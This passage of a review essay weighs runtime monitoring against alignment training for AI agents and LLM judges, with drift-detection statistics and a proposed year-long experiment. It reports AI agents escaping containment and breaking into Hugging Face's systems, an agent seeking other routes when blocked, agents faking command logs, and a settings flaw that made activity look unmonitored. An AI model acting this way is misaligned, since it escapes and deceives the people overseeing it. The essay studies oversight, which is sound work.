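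Some evidence suggests that the newer monitors work. When OpenAI replayed the recorded behaviour from the Hugging Face incident, its current monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents' first escape. In the original incident, the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems more than 30 hours after that point. But OpenAI had improved its monitors after studying this incident, and Diario TI notes that no independent validation has appeared.

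A better test was a real escape in September, when a model in training reached the internet through a misconfigured network service, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. A rule-based barrier had failed, and a model-based check detected the escape only after it had happened.

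InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report from 1 December, describes the newest statement, a proposal by OpenAI's chief executive and president to make monitoring a condition for building more capable models. Companies would have to show adequate safeguards each time their models were about to pass a set level of ability. At the first level, the criteria would focus on whether people can still monitor the models, because OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as abilities grow. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

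### Why the records fit more than one position

After the long-horizon incidents, OpenAI retrained the model and added a monitor before it restored access. In August, it again announced work on monitoring, alignment and containment together. Combining these measures is sensible, because testing each one separately would leave a known weakness open. But if serious incidents then stop, it will be hard to tell whether the retraining or the monitor was responsible.

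The records also contain only the failures that somebody detected. OpenAI has a partial remedy. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, its monitoring usually begins with simple classifiers, and a more capable model reviews whatever they flag. This reviewer also receives a random 5 percent of the activity that the classifiers let through. Suppose they let through 100,000 sessions, and the reviewer finds real problems in two of the 5,000 it sees. That would suggest that about 40 of the 100,000 contained a problem. But if the reviewer detects only half of such problems, the true number is nearer 80, and the sample can't reveal this because it doesn't measure what the reviewer misses.

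In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) point out that most independent evaluators test models from outside and do not see how a company monitors its own agents. In March 2026, an employee of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several previously unknown weaknesses. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. They could not query the model involved and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous access and detailed public reports at least every quarter.

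Even complete records of this kind would mostly cover systems' actions rather than their judgements. Of the episodes above, only the GPT-4o update mainly concerned the quality of a system's opinions, and that system's weights had just changed. None of these records compares one unchanged system's judgements over months of work with fresh human judgements.

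## Tests that would tell the positions apart

Records of how a system performed seldom show why it performed well. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) illustrates this with two imaginary hospitals that use the same diagnostic system and both find it 94 percent accurate. One hospital introduced it through a randomised trial, logs the cases in which doctors overrule it and monitors it for drift. The other let doctors use it where they found it helpful and has only the accuracy figure. Srivastava and Sah conclude that only the first hospital can defend its decision to use the system. Choosing between the positions on AI judges requires the kind of evidence the first hospital collected.

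### A crossed experiment

A suitable experiment would compare two versions of one model, one with weaker alignment training and one with stronger, each run with no check, with a rule-based check and with a model-based check. The researchers would keep the weights, instructions and checks fixed for a year. Every three months they would collect new items, have people label them without seeing any AI verdicts, and give them to all six combinations of model and check.

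The task should involve both actions and judgements, because a check may work much better on one than the other. An agent that reviews conference papers and manages files in the submission system would be suitable. The researchers would need about 900 labelled papers in each round to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the agent's error rate from 15 to 20 percent. The same labels can be used for all six combinations, but several reviewers would need to label each paper because individual reviewers disagree so much.

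Researchers have already tried parts of this design. *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (2026) compares six ways of governing AI agents, which differ in what the agents know about a rule and how the system enforces it. It counts a violation as attempted when an agent chooses a forbidden action, and as realised only if the action takes effect. A check can block forbidden actions without making the agent less likely to attempt them, so a fall in attempts is better evidence about training than a fall in realised violations. For paper reviews, researchers could record each score before and after the check.

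*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) describes an easy way to count attempts. It compares runs of the same benchmarks with and without rule-based guardrails. In the runs without them, the software only recorded which actions the rules would have blocked. This works for single verdicts, but an agent that takes many steps also needs a live check, because it may look for another route when blocked, as OpenAI's long-horizon model did.

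Good behaviour on familiar tasks does not reliably predict good behaviour on new ones, so each round needs new items. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026), a model with safety training never broke the restrictions in 48 attempts at the kind of task it had trained on. On a kind of task left out of its training, it broke them in 27 of 48 attempts, almost as many as the base model's 29. Checks have the same weakness. In *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), Llama Guard 3, a model that screens text for harmful content, missed 15 percent of a curated set of violations but 46 percent of the planted instructions in a test of tool-using agents.

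Only the runs without a check can show what training achieves alone. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) compares three training runs, all with a safety guardrail in the model's context. The run with the highest reward during training produced no improvement on new test items once the researchers removed the guardrail.

### What each position predicts

The table shows whether each possible result, measured over the year, would count for or against a position.

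| Result | Static training is insufficient | Good training lasts | Runtime checks are sufficient | Both layers are needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong training without a check gets worse on new items | For | Against | Neutral | For |
| Strong training without a check stays good on new items | Against | For | Neutral | Against |
| With the same check, weak training does as well as strong, and both stay good | Neutral | Neutral | For | Against |
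| With the same check, weak training does worse than strong | Neutral | Neutral | Against | For |
| A frozen judge repeats its verdicts on old items | Neutral | Neutral | Neutral | Neutral |
| A rule-based check stops the actions its rule forbids | Neutral | Neutral | Neutral | Neutral |
| A new version of the judge gives different verdicts | Neutral | Neutral | Neutral | Neutral |

The last three results would not tell the positions apart, because every position allows for them. A frozen judge's verdicts on old items can change only through noise, and a working rule by definition blocks what it forbids. Comparisons between versions, including the ICLR tests due in December 2026, don't show how the old version would have performed if it had stayed in use.

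Weak training with a check might prevent as many harmful actions as strong training with the same check, but produce worse reviews. The runtime-sufficiency claim would then hold for safety but not for evaluation quality. This seems the most likely outcome, because a rule can determine little about a review.

Ng and colleagues would probably expect training to make little difference once a good check is in place. They write that training was "either irrelevant or counterproductive" in every agent failure they describe. From the titles of 28,560 conference papers, they also estimate that 8 to 12 times as many papers address alignment during training as address runtime software. This imbalance may be one reason so few experiments vary both training and runtime software.

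*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) makes a prediction that none of the four positions makes. It argues that safety training can make a model less safe, so strong training could do worse than weak training even without a check. According to the paper, this happens because a model can't learn to stay within its authority if its input omits what the user intended and authorised. Researchers could test this explanation by adding that information to the input in some runs.

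A stable year would not refute Spizzirri, because he thinks fixed specifications are often adequate for bounded, monitored tools. He predicts that the gap between behaviour in training conditions and behaviour in new ones grows as models become more capable, because more capable systems are better at detecting and exploiting the difference. To test this, researchers would have to repeat the experiment with several increasingly capable models and with more autonomous work. If he is right, the most capable models' performance on new items should fall the most when they run without a check. Successive models differ in much besides ability, though, so a trend across three or four of them would be only suggestive.

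### Telling a changed judge from a changed product

If the error rate rises during the year, the researchers still have to find the cause. Companies that use one model to grade another have the same problem. When the average grade falls, either the product has got worse or the judge has become stricter. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes running two alarms side by side to tell which has happened.

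The first alarm comes from the main monitor, which tracks the product's answers. A cheap judge scores every answer, and a more expensive one scores a sample to correct the cheap judge's errors. The monitor keeps a separate record for each combination of topic and criterion, such as helpfulness in creative writing, and looks for a drop of more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Li found this separation necessary because a monitor that pooled all topics never detected a mild fault confined to one.

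The second alarm uses an anchor set of up to 200 answers with human labels. At regular intervals, the expensive judge scores a randomly chosen anchor again. Changes in the product can't affect these old answers, so a lasting change in their scores must come from the judge. If $y$ is the judge's new score and $h$ the human label, the method rescales the gap between them to

$$g = \frac{y - h + 1}{2},$$

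and compares it with $q_0$, the average value of $g$ when monitoring began.

An e-process is a running measure of evidence that people can check as often as they like without inflating the rate of false alarms. It works like a gambler's winnings in a fair game. The evidence starts at 1, and each anchor multiplies it by

$$e = 1 + \lambda\,(q_0 - g),$$

where $\lambda$ is the size of the bet, which the method sets from earlier anchors only. If the judge has become harsher, $g$ tends to fall below $q_0$ and the evidence grows. A second process with a minus sign in place of the plus grows if the judge has become more lenient. If the judge has not changed, the bets are fair and the expected value stays at 1. A theorem by Jean Ville from 1939 then implies that the evidence has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever reaching 100.

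In Li's main experiment, the judge scored answers on five criteria, which required ten processes. Each process raised an alarm if it reached 100, so the chance of any false alarm was at most 10 percent. Ordinary significance tests lack this protection. When Li repeated a standard test at the 5 percent level after every new anchor, it raised a false alarm in 75 percent of the runs in which nothing had changed.

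The two alarms can go off in either order, because a stricter judge also lowers the product's scores and so can trigger the main monitor. If the main alarm goes off first, Li's method therefore waits for a set number of further items, called the guard window. If the anchor alarm goes off within that window, the method attributes the change to the judge. Otherwise, it attributes the change to the product.

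### A worked example

Suppose a judge scores a single criterion and agrees with the human labels on average, so $q_0 = 0.5$. With two processes and a false-alarm rate of 10 percent, Li's formula puts the threshold at $2/0.1 = 20$. After item 300, the provider changes the judge, which now scores every anchor 0.2 too low. Each gap becomes $g = (-0.2 + 1)/2 = 0.4$. With $\lambda$ fixed at 1, each anchor multiplies the evidence of harshness by $1 + (0.5 - 0.4) = 1.1$.

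| Anchors since the change | Item | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1 |
| 10 | 350 | 2.6 |
| 20 | 400 | 6.7 |
| 31 | 455 | 19.2 |
| 32 | 460 | 21.1 |

With one anchor for every five items, the anchor alarm goes off at item 460. If the main monitor raised its alarm at item 400, a guard window of 50 items closes at item 450, before the anchor alarm, and the method wrongly attributes the main alarm to the product. A window of 300 items is still open at item 460, so the method correctly attributes the main alarm to the judge.

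Even an unchanged judge sometimes differs from the human label on individual anchors. Suppose it scores half of them 0.2 too low and the other half 0.2 too high. Each low score multiplies the evidence by 1.1 and each high score by 0.9, so each pair multiplies it by 0.99. After 32 anchors, the evidence has fallen from 1 to 0.85. Smaller changes take longer to detect. A judge that became harsher by 0.07 instead of 0.2 would trigger the alarm only after 88 anchors, or 440 items.

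### How well the method worked

Li tested the method on 1,498 answers from chat assistants and 1,498 summaries, all with human ratings. He built 60 streams of 1,200 items from each collection for each condition, with the change at item 300. In one test, Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the expensive judge and was slightly more lenient on most criteria. In another, the judge stayed the same but received a stricter prompt. The stricter prompt was the harder test because the main monitor detects only falling scores, so a more lenient judge can't trigger it. In half of the strict-prompt runs, the product also got worse.

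| Change | Guard window | Assistant answers: judge blamed | Summaries: judge blamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| More lenient replacement | Not decisive | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| Stricter prompt | 50 items | 91 of 120 | 115 of 120 |
| Stricter prompt | 300 items | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |

These results came from using 200 anchors and scoring one for every five items. With 50 anchors and one scored for every twenty items, the method wrongly attributed the decline to the product in 98 of 120 runs on assistant answers, even though a large synthetic shift had lowered the judge's scores by 0.25. An anchor set that is too small and too rarely scored is therefore worse than having none here, because it gives a wrong cause that looks reliable. When only the product had got worse, the method with the original settings identified this in 41 of 60 runs on assistant answers and 56 of 60 on summaries. It cost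 about 64 percent as much as having the expensive judge score everything.

When both alarms go off within the window, the method always attributes the problem to the judge. The product may also have a problem, but its scores aren't reliable until someone recalibrates the judge. The anchor alarm also detects only changes in the average gap. A new judge that was harsher on weak papers and more lenient on strong ones, as the newer Gemma was in Zhang and Yang's study, could leave that average unchanged. Researchers running the crossed experiment should therefore also compare how the judge orders the anchors, and give any model-based check its own anchor set.

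### When the standard itself has moved

The method depends on the old human labels still being right. If people's standards change and the judge stays frozen, no alarm goes off. If developers retrain the judge to follow the new standard, its scores move away from the old labels and set off the alarm, even though the judge has improved. Li recommends relabelling the anchors from time to time but did not test this.

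In one possible test, people label 200 papers "accept" or "reject" in 2024. In 2026, a new panel, recruited in the same way, labels the same papers as if they were new submissions, without seeing the old labels. Suppose the new labels differ from the old ones on 44 papers, or 22 percent. Part of this is ordinary disagreement. To measure that part, a second 2026 panel labels the papers too, and the two 2026 panels differ on 24 papers, or 12 percent. The other 10 percentage points are evidence that the standard has changed, and chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large with 200 papers. Detecting a change of only 3 points would take well over a thousand papers.

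Together with the judge's own verdicts, the new labels narrow down why errors on new items have risen.

| Judge's verdicts on the anchors | Human labels on the anchors | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | The new items differ from the anchors |
| Changed | Same | The judge has changed |
| Same | Changed | The standard has moved and the judge has not followed |
| Changed | Changed | Both have moved, and the new labels show whether the judge moved in the right direction |

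The third row describes what Spizzirri's closure argument predicts for a frozen judge. Researchers could then retrain a copy of the judge on the new labels. If its errors fell back to their old level and stayed there until the next relabelling, scheduled retraining would be good enough in practice, whether or not it solves the problem in principle.

Relabelling can't reveal a change that the raters themselves don't notice, as in Spizzirri's example of explanations that are clear but not faithful.

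### Errors that the judge and the check share

The crossed experiment should also measure how often the judge and its check fail on the same items. Suppose a judge passes 200 bad items out of 10,000, and its check misses 10 percent of bad items in general. If the check also misses 10 percent of those 200, 20 get through. But if the two share blind spots, the check may miss far more of the bad items the judge passed. If it misses 60 percent, 120 get through, six times the number expected from its general miss rate.

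A figure near 60 percent is realistic for some tasks. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers in 400 labelled pairs. Each model was wrong about 8 percent of the time, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. If two judges have the same error rate $p$ and their errors have correlation $\rho$, the chance that the second is wrong where the first is wrong is

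$$p + \rho\,(1 - p) = 0.08 + 0.56 \times 0.92 \approx 0.60.$$

If the errors were independent, the overlap would be 8 percent. The 95 percent interval for the correlation is 0.42 to 0.68, which corresponds to an overlap of 47 to 71 percent.

Using another company's model for the check would not have helped much. Among the six leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested, errors were about as strongly correlated between companies (0.42) as among Google's own models (0.40). Errors were much less correlated between leading models and small open ones (0.07), but the small models were wrong about a third of the time. By similar arithmetic, a small model would still miss roughly 45 percent of a leading model's mistakes and would wrongly flag about a third of its correct verdicts.

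A different kind of model may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a cheaper type of judge built by another company. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), all 32 judges disagreed with the human label on 38 items in one task, 8 in another and 4 in a third. If their errors had been independent, the expected number in each task would have been far below one.

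Some items may be hard or have wrong labels, which would produce the same pattern even if the models shared no flaw. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, as measured by the small models' errors, the correlation among the leading models hardly changed on the main dataset and fell from 0.42 to 0.38 on a second. The cause matters for building a better check, but the same number of bad items gets through either way.

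To estimate the overlap, researchers need human labels for items that the judge passed, together with the check's verdict on each. General accuracy figures for the two models are not enough. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two models gave the same answer about 60 percent of the time when both were wrong. That figure is not enough either, because it measures how similar the two models' errors are, while the calculation above depends on how often the second model errs at all.

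The main difficulty is that mistakes, meaning bad items that the judge passed, are rare. A random sample of 1,000 items would contain only about 20. If the check missed 12 of the 20, its true miss rate could be from about 39 to 78 percent. Labelling all 10,000 items would yield 200 mistakes and narrow the range to between 53 and 67 percent. Planting bad items takes less work, but Llama Guard's results show how much a miss rate can depend on the kind of item.

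The crossed experiment should also measure the overlap between the judge's errors and the check's errors in every round, because a system in which each looks stable could still miss more errors if the two became more alike in what they get wrong. Pacchiardi and colleagues warn that a monitor calibrated on a model at release may miss new kinds of failure as the model learns, and may raise false alarms about things the model has since learned to handle. Held-out monitors have already got worse in this way when the model they watched was trained further.

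### Whether Spizzirri's signatures can be measured

Spizzirri lists four signs that a system with an open specification must show to support his theory. The system would respond to the same moral reasons when circumstances change, and resolve conflicts between values case by case instead of by a fixed ranking. It would also revise its concepts when new moral categories appear, and resist manipulation. He calls these signs testable but concedes that current methods can't measure them in leading models.

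Spizzirri suggests using tools from interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes an answer. Researchers would look for parts of the network that track morally relevant features of a case and check whether those parts influence the decision. They would also need to distinguish a part that tracks fairness from one that tracks whatever earned rewards in training, even though the two may respond alike on every available example. Spizzirri acknowledges that he offers no criteria yet for telling a system that responds to moral reasons from a skilful imitation, and leaves this to later papers.

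Behavioural tests could already cover some of this. For the first sign, researchers could change one relevant fact in a case, such as whether a patient consented, and then one irrelevant fact, such as the patient's name. A good judge should change its verdict only when the relevant fact changes, even in unfamiliar kinds of cases. For the third, researchers could wait until people draw a new distinction, such as the one between clear and faithful explanations, and see whether the judge starts to apply it without retraining.

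The second sign is harder to test. A frozen model can weigh liberty against safety differently in every case if its fixed weights encode a complicated enough rule, so varied verdicts don't show that the specification is open. The third and fourth can also conflict. If users persuade a judge to drop an old category, its behaviour changes in the same way whether this was a proper revision or successful manipulation. Telling the two apart requires an independent view of whether the new category is better, so the test depends on human labels again.

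Even good measurements of all four signs would mainly show whether an open system works, not that closed systems fail. The crossed experiment is a more direct test of whether closed systems fail, and it doesn't require settling what counts as responding to moral reasons.

### What outside evaluators would need

Evaluators with ordinary access to a commercial model can already rescore an anchor set, collect new human labels and measure how far the errors of public models overlap. They usually can't confirm that the weights have stayed the same, switch off a company's internal checks or see a verdict before any check has changed it.

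The crossed experiment also needs versions of a model with different amounts of alignment training. Companies save these versions, called checkpoints, during training. Charnock and colleagues point out that a company can give evaluators access to checkpoints the same way it gives them access to released models, without delaying a release. But early and late checkpoints also differ in ability, so a fair comparison would need two versions with the same general training followed by different alignment training. For a closed model, only the developer can make these.

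Evaluators must also be able to verify that a check was running. When METR examined Anthropic's internal monitoring, it found that changing a single setting could make an agent's activity appear to come from a different program, which made monitoring less likely. METR considered this flaw very hard to find without knowing Anthropic's systems. In a crossed experiment, the flaw would have put unmonitored runs in the monitored group. OpenAI had reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1 percent of traffic, yet its monitors were not running on the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack.

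Logs can be incomplete or false. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood Research estimated that about 10 percent of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts. They also found techniques for faking the record of the agents' commands in about 7 percent of the transcripts they reviewed. Evaluators therefore need records from the surrounding systems as well as the agent's own transcript. They also need to know what a monitor reads, since METR found that access to a model's reasoning raised average detection rates from 52 to 80 percent.

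The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have promised independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would also need funding. The AI-assisted analysis of the Hugging Face transcripts alone cost about 400,000 dollars, and a year of fresh human labels would be a further expense. Running powerful agents without checks would be dangerous outside a sealed environment, but a model may recognise such an environment as a test.

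Researchers could avoid most of these obstacles by starting with an open model that reviews papers or marks practice essays. They could train both versions themselves, keep the weights fixed and record every verdict before and after each check. People would still make the real decisions, so a bad verdict in the runs without a check would do little harm. The results would apply only tentatively to the most capable commercial models, but the study would provide the year-long comparison with fresh human labels that existing studies lack.
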